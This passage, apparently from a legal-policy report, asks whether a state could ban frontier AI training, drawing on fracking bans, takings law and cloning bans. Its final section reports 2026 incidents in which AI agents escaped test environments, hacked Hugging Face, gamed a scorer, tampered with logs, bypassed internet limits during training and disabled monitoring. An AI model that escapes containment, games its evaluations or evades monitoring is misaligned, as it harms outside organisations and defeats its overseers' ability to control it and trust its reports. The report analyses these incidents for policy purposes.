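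Critics thought the evidence was too weak to justify a total ban. The National Law Review said the official findings rested on "somewhat vague assertions of unquantified public health risk". Fazio and Strell (2015) pointed out in *Fracking Report Concludes More Health Studies Are Needed* that the health department, whose report was the basis for the decision, did not have the power to regulate or prohibit fracking. Martens had to issue the legally binding findings himself, which he did in 2015.

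A legislature could likewise argue that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe from frontier training is, that the safeguards are untested at the scale companies plan, and that developers should therefore show that training is safe before they continue. The model statute's third clause works this way. But New York's first decision came from an agency that already had a permit system and had received more than 260,000 public comments on drafts of its review. No state issues permits for training runs, so a training ban would have to begin with a statute, as Vermont's fracking ban did.

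New York wrote its fracking ban into statute in 2020. The law forbids state officials to issue permits for wells that use high-volume fracking, as *Hydrofracking Ban Codified in New York* explains, and it added a moratorium on fracking with gelled propane until the environmental department had studied that method. The state defined high-volume fracking as using at least 300,000 gallons of water in a well, which made the ban easy to apply but also easy to avoid. A Texas company, Southern Tier Energy Solutions, asked landowners to lease their land for gas extraction with liquid carbon dioxide instead of water. Lawmakers passed a bill in March 2024 to prevent this, Newsday (2024) reported. The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* extended the ban on permits to extraction with carbon dioxide, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the change, according to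 Food & Water Watch's *Legislators, Environmental & Health Leaders Applaud Gov. Hochul*.

Developers with more efficient training methods could similarly stay below the model statute's compute threshold. New York's legislature took about four years to close its gap, and in AI several generations of models would be released in that time.

### When a ban takes property

A ban can be a valid use of the police power and still cost the state money. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when government takes private property for public use, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies that rule to the states. Seizing a farm to build a road is clearly a taking. Cases are harder when owners keep their property but lose the right to use it as they planned. An owner who wins such a case normally receives payment, and the ban can remain, though a state facing a very large bill might repeal it.

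Mugler received no compensation when Kansas made his brewery nearly useless. Justice Harlan reasoned that a state does not take property by forbidding a use that the legislature considers harmful, because the owner still has the building and may use it for anything lawful.

The Supreme Court applied this reasoning even to a very large loss in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915). J. C. Hadacheck made bricks on eight acres that he had bought before Los Angeles annexed the area. The city then banned brickmaking there because of the smoke and dust. Hadacheck said his land was worth about $800,000 as a brickyard and no more than $60,000 for other purposes, a fall of more than 90 percent. The Court upheld the ban without compensation, even though the brickyard had been there before most of the neighbours. The justices noted that he could still dig clay on the land and make the bricks elsewhere, although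 he said hauling the clay would be too expensive.

Seven years later, in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon*, the Court set a limit. A coal company had sold the surface of some land but kept the right to mine beneath it. Pennsylvania then banned mining that would make houses sink. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a regulation becomes a taking if it goes too far, and that this ban did because it made mining the coal commercially impracticable.

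The Court did not say how far is too far, and *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) supplied the test that courts still use in most cases. The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build a 55-storey office tower above the station, and the city refused because the building was a landmark. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion directed courts to weigh three things:

- the economic effect on the owner
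- how far the rule upsets expectations on which the owner had based an investment
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it physically occupies the property or adjusts the benefits and burdens of economic life

The railroad lost. It could still run the station at a reasonable return, and the Court considered the whole property, not just the airspace where the tower would have stood. The choice of what to count as the property can decide a case, because an owner who loses all the airspace above a building has lost everything if the property is the airspace, but perhaps a fifth of the value if it is the building.

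*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) created a stricter rule for total losses. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later South Carolina barred him from building houses on them. A trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a state must pay the owner when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless the state's established property and nuisance law already prohibited that use.

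Scalia also reinterpreted *Mugler* and *Hadacheck*. He reasoned that a legislature can describe almost any restriction as preventing harm, so simply declaring a harm cannot excuse a state from compensating an owner when a restriction destroys all of a property's value. But he accepted that new knowledge can reveal a previously unrecognised nuisance. He gave the example of a nuclear plant found to stand on an earthquake fault, which the state could order removed without compensating the owner. To treat a data centre the same way, a state would have to show that existing nuisance law covered the danger, and judges have no tradition of treating computation as a nuisance.

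Temporary bans usually fall under the *Penn Central* test. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners around Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while officials wrote a development plan. They argued that they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Court declined, by 6 votes to 3, to treat a moratorium as an automatic taking, since the land would regain its value when the moratorium ended. It suggested, however, that courts should be sceptical of a moratorium of more than a year.

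### Gas owners in court

The outcome of a claim against a fracking ban depends heavily on what the claimant owns. A New York farmer who hoped to lease land for fracking still has the farm and may still permit smaller conventional wells, so the loss is large but well short of total. A company that owns only the gas rights in shale has a much stronger claim, because it may be unable to extract the gas profitably without fracking and has nothing else to use.

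In *Miller Brothers v. Department of Natural Resources* (1994), the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled that the state had taken the property of mineral-rights owners by barring oil and gas drilling beneath a protected area of dunes. The state eventually paid tens of millions of dollars. But its restriction covered every method of extraction, whereas New York's covers only particular methods.

No court appears to have ordered a state to compensate property owners for a statewide fracking ban. The best-known New York decision, *Matter of Wallach v. Town of Dryden* (2014), concerned towns' power to ban fracking rather than compensation. New York's highest court rejected gas interests' argument that state oil and gas law prevented towns from using zoning to impose such bans. In *Morabito v. New York* (2020), landowners claimed that the statewide ban had taken their property. The federal appeals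 court dismissed the case without deciding that question, because the Eleventh Amendment generally protects states from such suits in federal court. An AI company seeking compensation from a state would probably face the same obstacle and have to sue in the state's own courts.

Timing also helped the states. Vermont had no fracking industry, Maryland had no active fracking, and New York acted before high-volume fracking began there. Owners in these states more often lost the prospect of drilling than an operating business. Mugler and Hadacheck, by contrast, had operating businesses, as would many of the companies affected by a training ban in Virginia, Texas or California.

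### A data centre under the model statute

The owner of a data centre would find it hard to prove a total loss. The model statute lets the owner keep the building, the chips and the electricity supply. The same chips can run finished models for users, train smaller models or run scientific simulations. Demand for that work is high now, so the property would keep much of its value even if training earned more.

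If a company spent $10 billion on a data centre and the ban reduced its value to $7 billion, the company would lose 30 percent, far less than the 92.5 percent that Hadacheck lost or the 75 percent that Mugler lost on his building. Under *Penn Central*, a court would also ask what the company could reasonably have expected. A developer that began building in 2021 could say that no state had seriously proposed limits on training. A developer that began in late 2026, with bills to restrict AI development already before legislatures, would have a weaker claim.

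The strict rule in *Lucas* protects land, so the chips need separate analysis. In that case, Scalia wrote that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least when its only profitable use is sale or manufacture for sale. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court held that Congress could ban the sale of eagle feathers people already owned without paying them, even though selling was the most profitable use. But the Court required compensation for a physical seizure in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the government claimed part of a raisin crop. The model statute's rule against seizing chips therefore protects owners and spares the state from having to compensate them for seizures.

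Specialised equipment is a harder problem. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so developers pay for very fast connections between them. Serving a finished model usually takes much smaller groups of chips. If $1 billion of the $10 billion went into connections that have little use after the ban, the owner would want the court to consider that billion separately and find it almost wholly lost. *Penn Central* and *Keystone Bituminous Coal Association v. DeBenedictis* (1987) both support considering the facility as a whole. In *Keystone*, the Court refused to treat 27 million tons of coal that companies had to leave in the ground as a separate property, since it was less than 2 percent of their coal.

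Contracts signed before the ban would probably cause more litigation than the buildings would. Suppose a developer has agreed to rent a data centre for ten years at $1 billion a year, solely to train frontier models. If the ban takes effect in the third year, either the developer pays for a facility it cannot use as planned, or a court excuses it from the contract and the landlord loses the rent. A takings claim over the lost bargain would be hard to win. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company lost a valuable contract to buy steel when the government requisitioned the manufacturer's output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it.

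The company could also invoke the Contracts Clause, which bars states from passing laws "impairing the obligation of contracts". Courts read the clause less strictly than it is worded, asking whether the law substantially impairs the contract and, if so, whether it is a reasonable way to serve a significant public purpose. A ban would have a good chance of surviving if it applied to everyone and concerned public safety, but not if the legislature had evidently aimed it at one unpopular company's lease.

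A state could reduce these claims by delaying the ban for a year, or by letting developers finish training runs that had begun before the governor signed it. Either concession would weaken the ban when it was supposed to be most urgent, and companies might rush to start larger runs before the deadline. The state could instead act at once and pay compensation for investments that have no other use, but this would be expensive.

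A ban need not waste the training already done on a half-finished model. A developer that had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations of a planned 3 × 10²⁶ when the ban began could do only another 10²⁵ in the state before passing the threshold, but it could copy the weights to a data centre elsewhere and continue. Hadacheck could not cheaply move his clay, and the owner of gas under a New York farm cannot move it at all. Because a model is easy to move, the developer has a weaker claim for compensation, but the ban is also less effective.

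Calling the model statute a conditional moratorium would give the state only a limited defence. The Tahoe moratoria ended after 32 months, whereas the model statute continues until an agency makes a finding, which may never happen. A judge could reasonably treat the ban as permanent when estimating the owner's loss. The state's better defence is that the property has other uses, which applies however long the ban lasts.

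### Harm near the well

Most of the harms on New York's list begin near a well. Inspectors can test a neighbour's water for methane, measure the air beside a drilling site and count the trucks on a road. The environmental department cited a study of 77 small earthquakes near Poland, Ohio, over nine days in March 2014, which researchers linked to fracking at a nearby well because of when and where they occurred. Its staff had also visited a site in LeRoy, Pennsylvania, where contaminants had run into a stream. State officials did not know how common or serious such events would be in New York, but they knew that they happened and roughly how.

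A frontier data centre also has measurable local effects, including noise and demand for electricity and water. These might justify limits on data centres, but they are a poor reason to ban frontier training in particular, because a facility that runs finished models can have the same effects. The model statute addresses what a trained model might later do or help someone do, possibly thousands of miles from the chips.

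The fracking analogy gives the state some support. New York's list of harms included both polluted water and climate change, to which methane from a well contributes wherever it drifts. But New York did not have to justify its ban by climate change alone, while a training ban would rest almost entirely on dispersed harms.

Uncertainty about frontier training may also be harder to resolve by waiting than uncertainty about fracking was. While New York refused permits, companies continued to frack in Pennsylvania, where researchers could compare people living close to wells with people living farther away. New York could wait for better evidence while Pennsylvania bore the risk. A state that bans frontier training can also learn from incidents elsewhere, but it cannot safely wait for them if the danger is a catastrophe that crosses borders. Years without a catastrophe would not prove that the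 next, more capable model was safe either. The agency in the model statute would therefore need evidence other than health surveys, such as tests of a model's behaviour and of the controls around it, and it might have to decide before researchers agreed on what those tests could establish.

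## Human cloning bans: forbidding research before it succeeds

The states that banned human cloning acted before anyone had cloned a human being, based on one cloned sheep and a guess about what someone might try next. They had no equivalent of the Pennsylvania wells that New York could study when it refused to permit fracking. Supporters of a training ban are in a similar position to the cloning states. They want to stop a result that no one has yet achieved, and they would do it by restricting the places where people are working towards it.

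### One technique, two uses

In February 1997, scientists in Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. In their technique, somatic cell nuclear transfer, a scientist removes an egg cell's nucleus, which holds nearly all of the egg's DNA, and replaces it with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell. If the egg starts to divide, it forms an embryo that is genetically almost identical to the donor of the body cell. Abel (1998), in *1997 California Legislative Service 688 (West)*, reports that the team made 277 transfers and implanted 29 embryos to get one live lamb.

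A cloned human embryo could have two uses. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer it to a woman's uterus, and she would give birth to a genetic twin of a person born earlier. In research cloning, scientists keep the embryo in the laboratory for a few days, then destroy it by extracting its stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. Both uses begin with the same laboratory work, so a legislature has to choose whether to forbid creating cloned embryos or only implanting them.

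Scientists in Oregon succeeded at research cloning in 2013, according to The New Atlantis' *Part Four*, a chapter of a report that opposes all human cloning. Nobody has substantiated a claim to have produced a cloned child.

### California banned the pregnancy, Michigan the embryo

State Senator Patrick Johnston introduced California's bill within weeks of the news about Dolly. The Los Angeles Times' *Bill Would Ban Cloning of Humans* (1997) reported that there was no evidence that anyone had cloned a human or was experimenting with it in California, though many scientists thought it was only a matter of time. Johnston presented a five-year moratorium as an alternative to both unrestricted commercial research and a permanent ban, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Rush by States to Ban Cloning Draws Ire, Again and Again*. Governor Pete Wilson signed the bill in October 1997, and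 four months later California was still the only state with such a law.

The legislature said it wanted the five years "to evaluate the profound medical, ethical, and social implications" of cloning a human being. It defined cloning as moving the nucleus of a human cell into a human egg with its nucleus removed, to start a pregnancy that could end in a birth. The law still allowed scientists to use the same technique to grow skin for burn victims. Florida legislators had been less careful in a 1997 bill that would have made it a felony to clone any human DNA, which laboratories do routinely in genetics research, drug manufacture and police work. Abel reports that the sponsors withdrew the bill once they understood this.

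California's cloning ban carried no criminal penalties. A company that broke it could be fined up to $1 million, or twice its gross gain from the violation if that was more, and would lose its local business licence. Abel thought losing the licence would deter companies more than the fine would. Basing the fine on gains would also suit a training ban. Under the model statute, a company that trained illegally for 90 days would face at most $900 million in civil penalties. If it then earned $5 billion from the AI model, California's formula would allow a penalty of $10 billion.

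The 1997 definition mentioned only human eggs, and it went out of date almost at once. In January 1998 a researcher reported using cow eggs with their nuclei removed to produce early embryos with DNA from sheep, pigs and monkeys. The law might not have covered someone who put a human nucleus into a cow's egg. The permanent version, which Governor Gray Davis signed in September 2002, covers human and nonhuman eggs.

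It also added a second definition, under which reproductive cloning includes creating a fetus "substantially genetically identical to a previously born human being", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*. The state health department may specify by regulation which procedures count. California thus bans both a procedure and a result. A training ban could similarly combine a limit on operations with a description of the forbidden system. But no agreed test can identify a superintelligent model the way a genetic test can identify a cloned fetus.

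Michigan banned human cloning in 1998. An analysis by the Michigan Legislature (1998) says the bills responded to the cloning of Dolly the sheep and to Chicago physicist Richard Seed's announcement that he would open a clinic to clone people. Seed never tested the law. The Michigan Legislature's *333.16274 Human cloning; prohibited acts* defined cloning as using nuclear transfer "to produce a human embryo", so the ban covered research cloning too. Under the Michigan Legislature's *750.430a Human cloning; prohibition* (1998), a violator can go to prison for ten years, pay a fine of up to $10 million, or both.

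The Michigan law is easier to enforce. An inspector who finds a cloned embryo does not have to determine what the scientist meant to do with it, and if no cloned embryo is made, none can be implanted. However, the law also forbids research that might lead to treatments.

The model statute follows Michigan's approach, because it forbids a large training run whatever the developer's purpose. A version based on California's would forbid training a model only if the purpose was to create superintelligence. That would achieve very little, because a developer could say, perhaps sincerely, that it was building a better programming assistant, and the model would be just as dangerous either way.

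### How many states followed

Congress never banned human cloning. In July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 to forbid all human cloning, but the Senate did not vote on the companion bill. Most members of Congress opposed reproductive cloning, but they could not agree on whether to allow research cloning, which left the states to decide for themselves.

States usually acted after alarming news. In late 2002, Clonaid, a company with ties to a religious sect, claimed without proof that it had produced a cloned baby. Between January and mid-March 2003, legislators in 21 states introduced 47 bills against cloning, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bills to Ban Human Cloning Multiply in States* (2003). At about that time, the Congressional Research Service's *State Laws on Human Cloning* reported that nine states had already enacted cloning laws.

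The New Atlantis' *Appendix*, a summer 2015 state-by-state survey, lists 17 states that banned human cloning. Seven of them, including Michigan and Virginia, banned both reproductive and research cloning, while the other ten, including California and Illinois, banned only reproductive cloning. The count may have changed since, because Rhode Island's ban was due to expire in 2017. Matthews and Moralí's later *Can We Do That Here?* covers a broader group of laws. It reports that 29 states had laws affecting human embryo research and that 11 of those states banned such research.

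Some temporary bans lapsed sooner than their supporters wanted. Louisiana's expired in 2003 when the legislature did not renew it, and Rhode Island had no ban between 2010 and 2013. The model statute has no expiry date, so it could not lapse as these bans did.

More than half the states had no cloning law in 2015. One of them was Oregon, where the 2013 experiments took place. Michigan would have treated the same work as a felony, but it had no authority over a laboratory in Portland.

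### Safety and morals

During its moratorium, California sought advice from a committee of twelve, with members from medicine, genetics, biotechnology, law, ethics and religion. The committee reported in January 2002, and *Cloning Californians* (Quintero, 2002) summarises its reasoning. It considered safety the most compelling objection to reproductive cloning. There was no direct evidence from humans, but biologists had serious theoretical reasons for concern, such as damage accumulated in the donor's DNA and faults in the way an egg resets an adult nucleus. President Clinton's bioethics commission had already agreed unanimously that there was no scientific justification for trying to produce a child this way.

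The committee also listed harms that experiments could not measure. A cloned child might feel less unique, parents might expect the child to repeat someone else's life, and families might no longer know who counted as a parent or a sibling. Legislators often combined the two kinds of objection. A 2002 federal bill, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2002), would have had Congress find that human cloning is "unsafe, immoral, and unacceptable".

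The mix of safety and moral objections matters because cloning could become safe. Abel pointed out that the state might then lose its medical reason for interfering with research and reproduction, so he thought the five-year limit made California's first law easier to defend. The New Atlantis argued against temporary bans because its main objections, that cloning exploits human life and distorts relations between generations, would hold however much the technique improved.

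California's committee recommended a ban with no end date. It noted that a later legislature could lift the ban but thought "the burden of going forward" should fall on people who wanted that change, much as New York later put the burden on fracking companies.

People who want to stop frontier AI also disagree about why. Some would accept a very capable model if its developer could show that it was safe. Others think it wrong to build a successor to humanity at all. The model statute is written for the first group. The second group would want a permanent ban like the one in Senator Sanders's bill and would have to defend it partly on moral grounds. That raises a separate question about what purposes a state may pursue.

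Legislators who banned cloning could also easily identify a potential victim. If a Sacramento clinic had produced a cloned child with severe birth defects, that child would have been a Californian whom the state could plainly protect. Legislators considering a training ban can't point to an equally obvious victim.

### Laws that no court has tested

Nobody appears to have challenged a state cloning ban in court, although Bioethics Today's *The Great Indiana Cloning Debate and Other Tales for Children* predicted that the first charges against a cloning scientist would immediately bring constitutional claims. The closest lawsuit was in Missouri, where the state constitution bans reproductive cloning and protects stem cell research. Critics of embryonic stem cell research sued to block $21 million in state grants, according to the Associated Press' *Cloning ban law likely not legal, trial judge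 says* (2008). Despite the headline, they were challenging how Missouri spent its money, not the ban.

The lack of challenges is weak evidence that the bans are constitutional. Federal courts decide only real disputes, so a challenger must usually show that a law is causing them harm or is likely to. Hardly anyone could show that about a cloning ban, because few scientists wanted to clone a person, and those who did could go to a state without a ban.

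Connecticut's 1879 law against contraceptives shows how long an unconstitutional statute can survive. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the law largely because Connecticut almost never prosecuted anyone under it. The state then convicted two people who had opened a birth-control clinic in New Haven, and the Court struck the law down in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), 86 years after its enactment.

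The 17 cloning bans are not 17 independent opinions about what the Constitution allows. Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma and South Dakota all define cloning as "human asexual reproduction" and continue in almost the same words, which also appear in bills before Congress. Legislators in these states evidently copied a text, which they could do without examining its legality themselves.

A law's long acceptance still counts somewhat in its favor. In *Walz v. Tax Commission* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld tax exemptions for church property. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that nobody gains a right to violate the Constitution by doing so for a long time, but that courts should not lightly set aside an open and unbroken practice. But those exemptions went back about two centuries, and the oldest cloning ban is less than thirty years old.

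The cloning bans show that legislators in states as different as California and Oklahoma thought they could forbid an experiment before anyone had succeeded at it. The Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over reproductive cloning in 1998, but states kept passing bans for another decade, and the federal government did not treat this as an intrusion. A state's lawyer could fairly cite this history to show that a training ban would not be a bizarre novelty, but it would be a mistake to cite it as precedent like *Mugler* or *Ferguson*.

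Abel expected California's first law to survive a challenge because the danger to the child outweighed any right to reproduce by cloning or to conduct the research. When he wrote, *Roe v. Wade* was still good law, and a would-be parent could have based an argument on it. That argument is weaker now that the Supreme Court has overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). An AI developer never had that argument, because it could claim a right to do research but no interest as intimate as having a child.

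### Pathogens and the weather

In May 2023 Florida banned research that makes dangerous microbes more dangerous. Field (2023) reported that Governor Ron DeSantis called Florida the first state to formally ban "gain of function" research, a loose term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. The federal health department was still considering whether to tighten its own funding rules.

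The Florida Senate's *Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research prohibited* (2023) prohibits "any research that is reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". A microbe is a potential pandemic pathogen if it is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It is enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent. The definition excludes naturally occurring pathogens, however deadly. The Department of Health enforces the ban by asking courts for injunctions, and the section itself sets no fine or prison term. Applicants for state or local research money must disclose whether their work falls under the definition.

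Florida's law is in one respect a better analogy for a training ban than the cloning laws are. The main victim of a failed cloning experiment would have been the cloned child, whereas an escaped virus could kill people with no connection to the laboratory, in Florida and far beyond it. The legislature did not wait for an accident in Florida, and it judged the research by what the product would probably be able to do, as supporters of a training ban want to judge an AI model.

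Under the "reasonably likely" standard, researchers must predict the result of an experiment before performing it. Florida reduces this problem by also prohibiting research that a federal or state agency has determined creates such a pathogen. A legislature could add a similar clause to the model statute for any planned AI model that a named agency had determined to be capable of causing mass casualties. The clause would cover an efficient model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the developer would know in advance that the ban applied.

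Florida's exemption for earlier work would be riskier to copy. The section does not affect research "funded or conducted before May 11, 2023", so it is unclear whether a scientist who had funding in April 2023 could start the experiment two years later. A university grant might sustain a small project for a few years, but an AI company that had raised $30 billion before the ban could argue that it had already funded its next several models. A training ban should probably exempt only runs that had physically begun.

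Florida's ban was still in its code in June 2026, according to Public.Law's *Chapter 381*. In July 2026, three years after Florida acted, the federal government adopted a policy for stopping high-risk life-sciences research.

States have also banned activities on much weaker evidence. In 2024 Tennessee prohibited releasing substances into the air for the express purpose of changing the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida made weather modification a felony in 2025, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Hardly anyone was practising weather modification in either state, and some supporters of the bans believed the discredited theory that aircraft trails come from a secret spraying programme. These laws mostly show how easy it is to ban something that few people do, so the fact that a ban has gone unchallenged is weak evidence that the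 state had the power to impose it.

### An industry instead of a clinic

California's first cloning ban did not force any company in the state to dismiss employees. Frontier AI training, by contrast, involves a great many people, and a ban would prevent developers from replacing models that earn them tens of billions of dollars a year. After *Ferguson*, the size of the industry would not by itself change the legal test, but a court would have to apply the test sooner because developers could show an injury on the day the governor signed the law. They could also afford to litigate every premise of the state's case.

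Legislators also had a clear place to draw the line on cloning. Implanting an embryo is a separate act that a doctor performs on a particular day, and it leads to a pregnancy that anyone can verify. California could forbid that act and leave the rest of the field alone. In 2004 the state's voters even protected research cloning in its constitution and committed $3 billion over ten years to stem cell research.

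Training has no such dividing point. The same run produces a model that can summarise contracts, help chemists and find flaws in software, for a company that wants to repair them or for a criminal. Capabilities also tend to grow with each new model, so no single day corresponds to the implantation of an embryo. A ban on the whole run would therefore deprive the public of much more than a ban on implantation did.

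The California committee's reasoning about research cloning could help a developer. The committee considered the argument that permitting research cloning would eventually lead to reproductive cloning, but it unanimously rejected a ban because the research might help hundreds of thousands of patients. Many members also thought that a ban would itself be unethical. A developer could make the same argument about a model that might speed up the search for new drugs, and could ask the state to regulate dangerous uses instead of banning training.

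Michigan would answer that it is safer not to create something than to rely on everyone to handle it properly afterwards. That argument is stronger for AI than for embryos in one respect, because a thief can copy a model's weights in hours but cannot copy a frozen embryo. But it assumes that the finished weights are dangerous even inside the developer's data centre, or that the developer cannot keep them there.

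## Whether training itself endangers people in the state

Legislatures often begin a safety law with findings, which are short statements of the facts that led them to act. For a training ban, most of those facts would concern AI agents. An agent is an AI model that can act by itself, for example by running programs or using websites. A legislature that passed the model statute at the end of 2026 might write the following:

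1. In July 2026, AI agents that a company was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into another company's computer systems.
2. AI developers have since disclosed other incidents, in training as well as in testing, and the public does not know the full number.
3. At least one developer has trained a model that it places at the highest level of cybersecurity risk on its own scale.
4. The state's hospitals, banks, power grid and emergency services depend on computers that such a model could attack.
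5. Many AI researchers believe that more capable models could kill large numbers of people or escape human control, although others disagree.
6. Nobody has shown that today's safeguards would work on the larger models that developers plan to train.

These findings are defensible, but they don't answer George Vest's objection in *Mugler*, because a computation in a data centre still hurts nobody. The legislature also has to explain how a training run leads to an injury.

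Local pollution would be easier to prove. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to help power a data centre for training its models, and in July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15 of them. But a state could limit turbines at every large data centre under ordinary environmental law, so exhaust, like noise or water use, is a poor reason to ban frontier training in particular.

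### Four routes from training to harm

A developer could lose control of a model while training or testing it. Before release, the developer could use a new model inside the company to write software or do research, and the model could do damage there. Someone could steal or leak the finished weights. Or the developer could release the model, and customers could misuse it or suffer from its mistakes.

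| Route | Where the harm would occur | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in training or testing | The developer's own systems, then any computer the model can reach | The developer, other organisations and their users |
| Internal use before release | The developer's own systems, and later any product built with the model's help | The developer first, then the public |
| Theft or leak of the weights | Wherever the new holder uses the model | Whoever the new holder attacks |
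| Release to customers | Wherever people use the model | Users and the people their actions affect |

None of these harms stays near the data centre. Only a loss of control can do damage during training, and probably only in the later stages. In pretraining a model only predicts text, but in reinforcement learning developers often give it tools, such as a computer on which it can run programs. With these it can take actions that its developer never intended.

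### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An internal research model comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

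OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI for a total of six days. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own environment, had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. The investigators thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and they did not describe a plan to hurt anyone.

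OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Some of the most important events came earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The agents had also entered other outside systems.

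The known harm is unauthorised access to several organisations' computers and the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. No physical injury is known.

The break-in happened during an evaluation, which weakens it as evidence for banning training. However, CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind it had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and that the company called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intends, and developers do most of that work in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the misbehaviour.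 If they did, training produced the dangerous tendency that the model acted on during the evaluation.

The model statute would not have made OpenAI's test illegal. A company could train a model in another state, bring the weights back and run the same evaluation. The ban would have prevented the break-in only by preventing OpenAI from creating the model. A legislature mainly worried about another escape would need to regulate testing too.

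### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, which it had misconfigured. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta has also found that its systems broke into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Incidents at several companies give a legislature a stronger case for a ban than repeated failures at one company would, because a ban would apply to all of them.

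The clearest incident in training itself came on 20 September. An agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a wider pause in training its most capable models. California later alleged in a lawsuit that the pause lasted from 25 September to 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

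The September incident appears to have harmed nobody, but it still matters to the state's case because it shows that a model can reach the outside world before its training ends. The company's lawyer could no longer argue that training is only arithmetic, but could fairly reply that the worst known result was a conversation with a chatbot.

OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra is a different kind of evidence because it concerns what a model can do rather than something it did. *Path to Astra* (2026) names Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, reserves that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The classification is based on OpenAI's evaluation of the model and does not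 record any injury.

That version of the framework also required safeguards for a Critical model during development. A state could cite this requirement as OpenAI's acknowledgment that such a model may be dangerous before anyone sells it. But OpenAI did not conclude that it should never have trained Astra. It began a limited release in September and restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

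### Whether narrower rules would be enough

A rule on testing could have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that guardrails the company already used in its products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. The company also planned tighter limits on network access, regular security tests and closer monitoring of its agents' written reasoning. A state could require all of these and send inspectors to check them. If ordinary precautions would have worked, banning the model looks excessive.

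The state could answer that OpenAI's ordinary precautions failed in July. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company reported in October that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A testing rule works only if a company applies it correctly to thousands of agents every day, including agents that try to avoid it. A training ban applies to a few large training runs, which are much easier to notice.

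The October disclosure is also relevant to how companies use models internally. A company that lets a model write its software gives the model access to valuable systems, perhaps including the systems that monitor it. A state could require the company to limit that access, prevent the model from changing the monitoring software and have people approve important changes. A training ban would help less, because the company could keep using its existing models to write software. It could also use them to find more efficient training methods, which would let it build a stronger model below the 10²⁶ threshold. A cap on AI-run research, like the one in California's November report, would address that danger more directly.

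The obvious alternative to a ban for preventing theft is a security rule. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A thief sending data out of the building at one gigabit per second would need about two and a quarter hours to copy them. If the state required the developer to limit the connection to ten megabits per second, the theft would take more than nine days, and guards would have a much better chance of noticing. But a dishonest employee might carry the weights out on a disk, and a foreign intelligence service might find a connection the developer overlooked. Once someone has copied the weights, neither the company nor the state can get every copy back.

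The risk of theft is therefore one of the state's better arguments for a ban, because no one can steal a model that was never trained. But none of the 2026 incidents is known to have involved the theft of a frontier model's weights, and the model statute would leave all existing weights in place.

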